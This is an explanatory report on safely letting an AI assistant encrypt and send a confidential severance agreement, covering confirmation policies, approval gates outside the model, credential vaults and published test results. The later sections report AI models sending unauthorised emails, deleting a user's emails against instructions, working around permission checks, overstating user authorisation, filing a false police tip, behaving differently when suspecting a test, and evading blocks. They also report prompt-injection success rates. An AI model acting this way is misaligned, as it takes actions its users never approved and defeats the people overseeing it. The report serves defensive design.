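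Picking the wrong contact is a much more common mistake, and the automatic check doesn't detect it. Yen acknowledges that the check doesn't establish who controls a phone number or username. If the assistant looked up the supplier by his phone number, the manager would see a green tick and the words "Encryption verified", whoever controlled that number.

### What stays readable

Email encryption has typically covered only the body of a message and left the subject line exposed, according to 2025 slides from ISOC-CH, the Swiss chapter of the Internet Society. An older standard included a way to protect the subject line, but few programs used it, according to *RFC 9788* (Gillmor, Hoeneisen and Melnikov, August 2025), the standard that offers a replacement. Common ZIP archives similarly encrypt the files but leave their names readable.

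An attachment called "Severance agreement" with the employee's name in it reveals the most sensitive fact before anyone opens it. The assistant should give the archive a neutral name and the email a neutral subject line. This may make the message harder for the manager to find a year later, but she can keep the descriptive name on her own copy.

A password sent in the same email thread as the archive protects the agreement only from someone who finds the archive elsewhere, such as in a downloads folder on a shared computer, and can't read the thread.

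The assistant's provider may also have seen the agreement. Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a prompt loses that protection while a model processes it (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the server that prepares the prompt and the server that runs the model both have to handle the user's text unencrypted. If the assistant read the drafts to choose between them, the provider's machines held the agreement in readable form before the assistant encrypted anything.

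*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) examines when AI processing of message content is compatible with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. It recommends processing the content on the user's own device where possible. If the content is processed elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use it, and it should be used only to fulfil that user's requests.

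Some companies now try to meet that standard on their own servers by running the model in a hardware zone that their staff can't look into. Meta announced such a mode for its chatbot in May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes how the user's device checks a certificate showing which code the server is running, and sends nothing unless that code matches the published version. Outside auditors found eight serious flaws, which Meta fixed before release. The chat accepts only text and keeps nothing after the user leaves, so it would not suit a job that has to wait overnight for a lawyer.

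These systems mostly shift trust rather than remove it. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users can't yet fully verify any of them and have to rely on the chip makers' designs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only protected hardware. These are only three cases, and the misuse of a secret does not show how it leaked.

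A simpler precaution is not to show the model the agreement's contents. A program on the manager's computer can encrypt the file if the assistant supplies only its name. The assistant then can't compare the three drafts, so the manager has to choose the right one, which takes perhaps a minute for a single file.

### Inspect first, then encrypt

Encryption hides a file from the company's own checks as well as from thieves. Many companies run leak-prevention software, which scans outgoing email and uploads for material such as pay figures or identity numbers. An encrypted attachment looks like random data to this software, which can block all such attachments or let them all through but can't tell which ones contain confidential material.

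The manager and the scanner therefore have to read the agreement before the encryption program runs. A company that scans files at its mail server can also encrypt them there after the scan. It could also use OpenPGP's support for several recipients to encrypt every file to a company key as well as the recipient's, so that the scanner can open it. That key would unlock every file, so the company would have to guard it more carefully than any one of them.

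Scanning would probably catch the assistant attaching the pay sheet or listing salaries in the covering note. It is much less useful for telling the Chens apart, because the agreement contains the same personal data whichever of them receives it. A scanner that looks only at content would be as likely to flag an email to the right Chen as one to the wrong Chen.

The manager's approval should cover only the version she saw. Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. When she approves a draft, the software records its hash, and the encryption program won't encrypt a file with a different hash.

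The same method can cover the remaining steps before the file is sent. After making a password-protected copy, the program opens it with the password and compares the hash of its contents with the approved hash. It then records the hash of the encrypted copy, and the mail program attaches only a file with that hash. This would stop both a wrong draft and the unencrypted original from being sent, without another approval prompt.

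The program should always work on a copy. Some encryption tools replace the original file, so if the password then goes missing, the company loses its only readable copy of the agreement. Whitten and Tygar similarly point out that if someone deletes a private key without a backup, anything encrypted with the matching public key can never be decrypted. One of their twelve participants forgot her passphrase during a 90-minute session. An assistant can lose a password just as easily if the session in which it generated the password has ended.

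### Holding back the password

With a password-protected archive, the manager gets a second chance after the email has gone.

Suppose the manager approves the agreement and the address on Monday afternoon. The program encrypts a copy with a random password and stores the password where the assistant can't read it. The assistant sends the encrypted copy, and the manager then calls the law firm at the number on its engagement letter and asks M. Chen what has arrived.

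If the lawyer describes the email and its attachment, the manager approves the release of the password, which goes to the lawyer's phone and not to her mailbox. If the lawyer has received nothing, the manager rechecks the address, finds that it belongs to the supplier, and deletes the password. The supplier can't open the file, and the assistant can start again with a fresh copy and a new password.

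If she takes the phone number from the address book entry that the assistant used, she will ring the supplier, who will truthfully tell her that the file has arrived. An email reply wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because "Got it, thanks" could come from either Chen.

In the earlier figures, an expected loss of $415 remained after the manager approved the email. If half of it comes from wrong recipients and half from wrong contents, a call that catches nine wrong recipients in ten reduces their half from $207.50 to $20.75. That saves about $187 for perhaps ten dollars' worth of the manager's time, more than twice what approving the email saved.

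The call to confirm receipt doesn't show whether the right file was sent. A lawyer who has received the wrong draft will confirm that it arrived, because she can't see its contents until she has the password. The manager could reopen her own copy to check it while she waits, but the procedure doesn't require this.

The manager also cannot take back an encrypted file sent to the wrong supplier. He can keep it for years, so the password has to be strong enough to resist guessing for that long, and the company must never use it for another file. Deleting the password includes deleting it from logs and from the assistant's stored conversations. The supplier already has any names that were in the subject line. If he also has the password, the manager has to ask him to delete the file, as she would with an unencrypted one. Whether the company has to report the incident is a separate legal question.

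If the assistant encrypts the agreement with a public key alone, there is no password to hold back, so the manager has to make the call before the email goes out. If the assistant uses a link, it can send the link before outsiders have access, and the manager can open access after the call.

### Keys in the assistant's hands

Withholding the password protects the file only if the assistant can't release the password on its own. If the assistant generated the password, it is already in the assistant's context. The assistant could then email it because of a prompt injection, or because it took "send it to M. Chen" to include the password.

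Many assistants handle their own credentials no more carefully. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many frameworks for building assistants guide developers to store keys for outside services as unencrypted environment variables. These are settings that other programs in the same session can usually read. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report leaked live passwords because they were stored this way.

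*Agent Authenticator* (2026) examined five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which someone stole or misused an assistant's credentials. In each case, the assistant had picked up whatever keys were available in its environment. The keys gave broad access, anyone who found them could copy them, and the only protection was software running inside the assistant. The paper proposes an equivalent of passkeys, the sign-in keys that a phone or laptop keeps in secure hardware and uses without revealing them.

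Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault, a separate program that stores a secret and uses it on the assistant's behalf. The assistant's request to GitHub, a code-sharing service, succeeded, and the researchers did not find the credential anywhere they looked, including the assistant's settings and files. All 16 of their probes had the expected result. The test shows that an assistant can use a secret without seeing it, though it was small and run by the system's designers.

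A vault would fit the severance job well. The assistant would ask it to encrypt the agreement and return the locked copy. Later, the assistant would ask it to send the password to the lawyer's phone, and the vault would wait for the manager's approval before sending it. But the vault has no way to check whether a request makes sense, so if the manager approves the supplier's phone number, the password will go to the supplier.

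### How people have fared, and what an assistant changes

PGP appeared in 1991, but people still hardly ever encrypt their email. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) analysed 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users at a large university and found that 0.06% were encrypted. Difficult setup explains only part of this. Among people who had set up S/MIME, a rival standard to PGP, and had exchanged the certificates that contain their public keys, the average share of emails encrypted was still 3.36%.

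Laboratory studies show how people fail when they try to encrypt email. Whitten and Tygar gave twelve experienced email users 90 minutes to send a secret campaign itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. Three accidentally sent it unencrypted. One never worked out how to encrypt. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it, and only two of them corrected this before the session ended. Sixteen years later, researchers at Brigham Young University tested Mailvelope, a newer program that adds PGP to webmail. One pair out of ten managed to communicate securely, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

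Messaging apps encrypt automatically, so users only have to check the keys. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, asked 36 pairs of acquaintances to send a credit card number and make sure they were really talking to each other. The key check succeeded in 14% of attempts by pairs who had only heard about the threats, and in 79% of attempts by pairs who had also learned why they needed to compare keys. Finding and completing the check took eleven minutes on average.

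Most of the pairs who failed had tried to recognise each other instead of comparing keys, using video calls or questions that only a friend could answer. Neither method would expose an attacker who was secretly relaying their messages. Both would help with the two Chens, though, because a conversation tests whether this is the right person, which comparing keys cannot do.

Automatic checks save the eleven minutes, but users may not understand them. For *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 WhatsApp users about the app's automatic check. Participants struggled to see what threat it addressed, and some felt less secure after running it.

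None of these studies tested an assistant. An assistant would probably avoid most of the mistakes that caused participants to fail in 1999, since it can find the right command and is unlikely to confuse the sender's key with the recipient's. But many of those mistakes were noticed quickly. When someone encrypted the itinerary with their own key, the colleagues wrote back that they couldn't open it, and nobody had learned the secret. If an assistant uses the wrong Chen's key, the supplier can open the agreement immediately and may never write back.

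One of the three people who sent the itinerary unencrypted seems to have believed that the program had encrypted it automatically. The manager is in much the same position when her assistant reports that it has encrypted the agreement. A program can check the encryption for her, but it can't check in the same way that the recipient is the right one because, as Whitten and Tygar point out, only the user knows what she really wants.

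## How the assistant decides to stop and ask

A program can check whether the severance agreement is properly encrypted, but only the manager knows which M. Chen she meant. Someone has to make the assistant ask her at the right moment, because a language model has no built-in stopping point.

The model stops to ask by writing the user a message, such as "Shall I send the third draft to this address?", instead of the tool call that would send the draft. The software then waits for a reply. Developers influence this choice through training and written instructions.

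### Training and confirmation policies

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on many examples of how to apply its published principles, including how to use common sense when acting through software. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions in this process, so emailing a file without the necessary approval should score worse than asking first, and over many attempts the model develops a habit of asking.

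Before the model starts on the user's request, it receives a confirmation policy, written instructions that list the actions needing the user's approval. Astra's policy, for example, covers certain communications and purchases.

A developer can rewrite a policy much faster than retrain a model. OpenAI rewrote the policy for dots after the human testing described earlier. The new wording also worked in the tested scenarios where a dot had instructions never to ask permission.

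OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two layers of policy. OpenAI sets a policy for high-risk actions across its platform, and developers (companies that build products on the model) can customise a separate confirmation policy. If the two conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's.

A developer building an assistant for law firms could require it to ask before sending any email to a new address, and drop the questions about internal drafts. The developer's policy could not override the platform's rules. OpenAI does not define in the card which actions count as high-risk, so a company with confidential files should write its own rule for sending them.

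The policy's wording also has to make clear whether the original request counts as approval. For this job, the policy should require the manager's approval after the assistant has chosen the file and the address, because she told it to send the agreement to M. Chen before anyone had found two Chens and three drafts. Without that requirement, an assistant could reasonably conclude that it needs no further permission.

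The model can misread or overlook even a well-worded policy. Software that holds the email regardless of what the model writes provides separate protection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out OpenAI's principles, distinguishes between an assistant that pursues the wrong goal and one that understands the task but carries it out badly (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant might pursue the wrong goal because it misunderstood the user or because hidden instructions on a website misled it. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To limit mistakes in execution, the assistant should control side effects, stay within bounds and express uncertainty.

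The assistant can apply this test to the severance job. Searching the folder is harmless even if the assistant has misunderstood the manager, but emailing the wrong Chen is not. Asking which Chen she meant would not prevent the assistant from accidentally sharing the whole folder, because that would be a mistake in carrying out the request.

In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects a model acting through software to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. OpenAI therefore does not want the model to ask about every gap in a request.

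Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives similar guidance. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care with destructive actions, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. For a confidential file, that moment is just before the assistant sends it.

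The constitution also covers approvals that reach Claude through another AI system. If that system has no authority to approve the action itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it, and check consequential approvals against other information. For example, if the manager's assistant asked a second assistant to email the agreement, the second would have only the first one's report that she had approved sending it.

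Both companies leave much to the model's judgement. The phrases "as appropriate" and "most likely to be worth the delay" don't specify whether the assistant should ask before sending a particular email, so the confirmation policy has to specify this.

### How often assistants ask when they should

Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing approval for which the assistant did ask:

confirmation recall = needed questions asked ÷ actions that needed a question

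OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an early measurement in which ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use connected services such as Google Drive, asked for approval in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. For high-stakes communications, the figure was 99.9%. It always asked before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as those on a document in cloud storage. The GPT-5.6 card has comparable figures for later models, rounded here to whole percentages.

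| Model | General | High-stakes communications | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 99% | 98% |

The general score rose only from 91.0% to 93% in a year, and even that may not be an improvement. OpenAI called the 2025 figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The tasks may also have changed between the two cards.

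OpenAI also ran eight manual tests of ChatGPT agent on tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. It passed all eight, but this doesn't rule out a high failure rate, because an assistant that failed 31% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing all eight.

Recall does not measure needless questions. Suppose an assistant takes 2,000 actions, of which 100 need approval. At 93% recall, it asks about 93 of them and misses 7. If it also asks about 5% of the other 1,900, that adds 95 needless questions, which is just over half of all the questions the user sees. An assistant that asked about all 2,000 actions would have perfect recall. Developers would need to publish the number of needless questions alongside recall to show whether a model had become better at choosing when to ask or had just started asking more.

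Recall also doesn't measure whether the user gave a good answer. Under the earlier assumptions, one send in a hundred is wrong, and the manager catches 17% of wrong sends when asked. Of 100 wrong sends in 10,000, an assistant with 99% recall would ask about 99 if its missed questions were spread evenly, and the manager would approve about 82 of those. The remaining wrong send would go out without a question.

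Raising recall to 100% would prevent only 0.17 of a wrong send. Raising the manager's detection rate to 50% would prevent about 33.

But the missed questions may be concentrated among the sends that are wrong. An assistant that is confident it has the right Chen has less reason to ask, even when it has the wrong one. In the worst case, the 100 sends it fails to ask about are exactly the 100 that are wrong. Its recall would still be 99%, but the manager would have no chance to stop any of them. Testers could check for this by reporting recall separately for the cases where the assistant had made a mistake.

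### Workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI published a test that also measures harmful outcomes. Models worked in realistic email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately confusing, but each could be completed safely. It ran the test with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes, meaning harmful results that the user had not authorised. Each cell shows the figure without the policy, then the figure with it. "Data exfiltration" means moving data somewhere it should not go.

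| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
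| Security weakening | 7.3 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's, most likely because Astra had already learned most of what the policy contains. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow confirmation policies, and even without a policy it did better than any older model did with one.

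That doesn't explain why Astra's data-exfiltration rate didn't fall. Chance may be part of the reason, since 4.3% and 4.5% are practically the same. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 165,000 runs in each condition.

The older models' results suggest another reason. The policy reduced their unauthorised transactions by 81–84%, but their data exfiltration by only 38–52%. A model can easily recognise a purchase and apply a rule about purchases, but a wrongful disclosure can look like an ordinary part of the job. If an assistant attaches the wrong draft believing it is the right one, a rule against unauthorised disclosure gives it no reason to stop.

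It is also possible that Astra asked and the simulated user approved the disclosure. OpenAI does not report how often Astra asked in these tests, so the figures don't show whether Astra failed to ask or asked and got a bad answer.

If unrecognised mistakes are the main problem, a policy should depend on facts the assistant can see. To follow the rule "Ask before disclosing sensitive information to the wrong person", the assistant has to notice its own mistake. If the rule were "Ask before emailing any attachment outside the company", the manager would see the supplier's address even if the assistant was sure it was the lawyer's.

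With the policy, Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation, exfiltrated data in 4.6% of cases, about the same as Astra. On this measure, a company with a policy would have gained almost nothing by switching from Terra to Astra, although its overall rate would have fallen from 5.7% to 3.0%.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives a more favourable comparison. OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal benchmark of the hardest business scenarios, such as exposing confidential information or sharing a dashboard too broadly. Additional confirmation and automated review, in which a second model checks the actions, improved Astra's results further. OpenAI used this benchmark during training, so the results are weaker evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar work.

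A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In a separate simulation of coding work, OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Suspicion expressed in the written reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though a model could suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

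### When the job changes along the way

An always-on assistant has to remember what it may do as well as when to ask. The manager might allow a dot to use the personnel folder for one job, then withdraw that permission while the dot is still working.

OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority than the policy in Codex, its coding tool. On a harder selection of the workplace tests, dots had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84%, slightly lower than the same model's rate in Codex. This rate can't be compared with Astra's 3.0% because OpenAI used different tasks and counted only severe cases.

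In one test, OpenAI gave dots 49 tasks and changed something partway through each, for example by revoking a permission or narrowing what the dot was allowed to do. Dots passed 45 of the 49, or 91.8%. With so few tasks, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

Dots passed all 17 tasks in which permission was explicitly changed, so all four failures came from the other 32. OpenAI notes that the limits in those four were somewhat ambiguous. If the manager wants the dot to stop using the folder, she should tell it directly. But 17 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, so removing the dot's access to the folder is safer than relying on that instruction.

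In another test, each dot worked through an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it. The dot had to work out these changes from business records, earlier decisions, common sense and its confirmation policy.

OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for exceeding the dot's scope when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. Some increase is inevitable because a longer series offers more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven total tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The larger increase could mean that limits become harder to keep track of as work accumulates, though it could also be partly chance. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget improved the results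 in the longer series.

None of these runs involved a severe breach or exfiltration. OpenAI rated the violations as moderate, a category that includes editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. Carrying information over could still be serious in personnel work. A dot that helped with the pay review might later mention a colleague's salary in the covering note for the severance agreement. The manager could reduce this risk by starting the severance job in a fresh session without access to the earlier work.

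OpenAI also gave dots misleading notifications that encouraged them to jump to conclusions or take inappropriate actions. It found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which puts the failure rate on tasks like these below about 2%.

An assistant that asks for permission also has to wait for the user to answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where attacking outside systems was not allowed. Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these, Astra recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

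These were extreme scenarios, but automated messages are also common in office work. If the manager has left for the day, the assistant's question may get an out-of-office reply. A confirmation policy should specify that only a reply from her, about this file and this address, counts as approval.

### Asking too much and acting too freely

The main argument for fewer questions is that people delegate work so that they don't have to supervise it. An assistant that stops at eight in the evening to confirm a file name may sit idle until morning. Needless questions also make the manager less attentive to important ones, which in the earlier example did more harm than the time she lost answering.

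OpenAI moved in this direction with GPT-5.6. It had given earlier models extra cautious instructions to stop them from overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such instructions, so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, but both scored 0.44 on finishing difficult tasks correctly without overwriting anything. The same card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

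The argument for more questions rests on cases in which assistants went ahead when they should not have:

- NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.
- Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.
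- Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with a few cases of launching helper models with permission checks switched off, this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored.
- *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which assistants clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the assistant both overreached and deceived someone.

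The list of 44 can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many jobs went well. The 0.01% figure gives a better idea, but it is a share of single outputs. If each step of a twelve-step job counts as one output, that would mean fewer than about one job in 800.

In OpenAI's coding simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the changes under certain conditions. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper every available permission across the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The user then had no later chance to refuse the helper's actions. Changing an approval setting should therefore always require approval.

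Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases involving real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

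Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator.

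Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms in general. A person would probably have understood that lying to the police was also forbidden, but the model treated an action missing from the list as allowed. A confirmation policy that only lists the actions needing approval could lead to the same mistake.

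A complete list would not be enough either. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude also submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. Bot Mutiny reports that after these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Explicit instructions help a great deal. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. The test was a simulation, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to real work.

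For a given model, requiring the assistant to ask more often usually prevents more unauthorised actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. A better model can reduce both unauthorised actions and unnecessary interruptions. In the coding simulation, OpenAI flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But in tests where an error message or warning blocked a low-stakes task, Astra still looked for a way around the block in 19% of runs instead of stopping. Sol did so in 64%. In the severance job, an assistant that does this might respond to a failed sharing setting by choosing a looser one.

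The manager's company could deal with both problems by listing what the assistant can send without approval, such as the monthly payroll file, instead of the emails that need approval. Every other outgoing email, link, upload or form would require approval. If a sharing setting or an encryption step failed, the assistant would have to report the error and wait. Inside the company, it could search, draft and encrypt without asking, as long as it opened only the files the job required.

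## Permission rules and gates outside the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the AI assistant OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The assistant had done well on a small test inbox for weeks, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

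Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that her real inbox was too large for the "check with me" prompts she had used in the test, and mentions "compaction effects". A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long job approaches that limit, the software around the model replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction to wait, the model continues without it.

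The instruction could get lost because it was only text for the model to read, as were Yue's orders to stop. A confirmation policy is also text, although software usually supplies it again at every step. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A gate outside the model does enforce a boundary, because the email program receives nothing until the gate releases the tool call, regardless of what the model has forgotten or misunderstood.

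### How a gate handles one email

Yan built such a gate for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other software. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and its tools and sees every request. For the severance agreement, a complete gate would work like this:

1. It intercepts the tool call that would email the third draft to M. Chen, before the email program receives it.
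2. It classifies the consequence, in this case sending information to someone outside the company.
3. It looks up the standing rule for that consequence, which is allow, ask or never.
4. If the rule is "ask", it holds the call and keeps a copy of the attachment.
5. It shows the manager the address, the file and the access settings, which it takes from the held call and not from the assistant's description of it.
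6. It records her answer, the time and the exact details she saw.
7. If she approves, it runs the held call itself, so the assistant has no chance to write a slightly different one.
8. If the recipient, file or access setting changes before the email goes out, it cancels the approval and asks again.

Classifying tools is the step most likely to go wrong. Yan's proxy uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to classify each tool when the assistant first discovers it. The model uses the tool's name, description and accepted inputs to label what the tool does, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anyone besides the user. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest one. If no rule applies, the model fails or its labels are uncertain, the proxy asks the user.

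Yan compared these labels with those of three human annotators on 100 tools that the model had not seen, many of them deliberately difficult. The model got the main action right for 90% of the tools and the full set of actions right for 69%. Yan also ran a simulation on all 120 labelled tools, with a "never" rule for each kind of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. When uncertain cases were sent to the user, the share of missed blocks fell to 11% and the share of needless interruptions rose to 7%. This helped so little because the model's confidence was seldom low, even when its labels were wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

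Yan considers the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own, and did not test it against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. A company that gives its assistant a dozen tools can avoid most of this problem by labeling them by hand. But even perfect labels would not distinguish Chen the lawyer from Chen the supplier, because the proxy classifies the tool without looking at the details of each call, and emails to both get the same label. The standing rule must also depend on the recipient's address.

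### What one approval should cover

Software can carry out a different action from the one a person approved because, as Chen and colleagues point out, even a short delay leaves time for something to change. The gate should therefore compare the held call with the approval immediately before running the call. A new member on a mailing list counts as a new recipient, and a new file in a shared folder as a changed file. If the manager approved a link for the lawyer's account and the setting is now "anyone with the link", she has to decide again.

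An approval's time limit matters mainly when the assistant schedules the email for later. If the email is due to go out the next morning, a fifteen-minute approval would expire first and the assistant would have to ask again, but a week-long approval would still be valid.

Each approval should work only once. Suppose the email program sends the agreement to the lawyer but loses its connection before it can confirm this. The assistant gets an error and tries again. If the approval is reusable, the lawyer gets a second copy, or the supplier gets one if the assistant has wrongly changed the address in between. If the approval is single-use, the gate blocks the second attempt, and the manager can check her sent mail before deciding what to do.

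None of this helps if the assistant can send the file by another route. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found one when they tested ChatGPT in May and June 2026. In its chat mode, ChatGPT required the user's approval for every action that had a permission setting. In its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions, and it opened Gmail freely. An assistant may well look for such a route when a gate blocks its request. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a block in 19% of the low-stakes tests described earlier.

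The remedy is to give the assistant credentials that can do very little. For the severance job, it needs to read one folder, look up contacts and create drafts. Only the gate would hold the credential for sending email. If the assistant opened webmail in a browser, it would not be signed in. MiniScope, one of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, calculates the smallest set of permissions a task requires. The user should also be able to use a phone to revoke a credential, which would have let Yue stop further deletions without the assistant's cooperation.

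Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, gave users no way to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it. If a manager had let the assistant read the whole personnel folder last month, starting the severance job in a new session would not stop someone from reopening the old one and restoring that access.

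### Gates and prompt injection

The gate should sit outside the model because an assistant can lose track of its own user's instruction, as Yue's did. Prompt injection is a second reason, because a stranger's instructions can replace the user's.

In the September 2026 results described earlier, none of the 16,600 attack emails against dots succeeded, while Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts per scenario against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tested dots with an automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote a single email after seeing how the dot had responded. All 2,638 attempts, across 100 such series, failed.

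The 16,600 emails are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If each were an independent trial, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.02%. But OpenAI sent them in 100 batches of about 166, and the early attacks in a batch may make a dot more likely to resist the later ones. If each batch counts as one trial, the results show only that an attacker would succeed in fewer than about 3% of such batches.

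Gray Swan drew its 1,810 attacks from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a round in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. Gray Swan selected the attacks for its benchmark, and they covered coding and other software as well as email, so 8.5% is not the risk from an average malicious message. If each of the fifteen attempts were equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. That rate is low, but an attacker can send fifteen emails with almost no effort.

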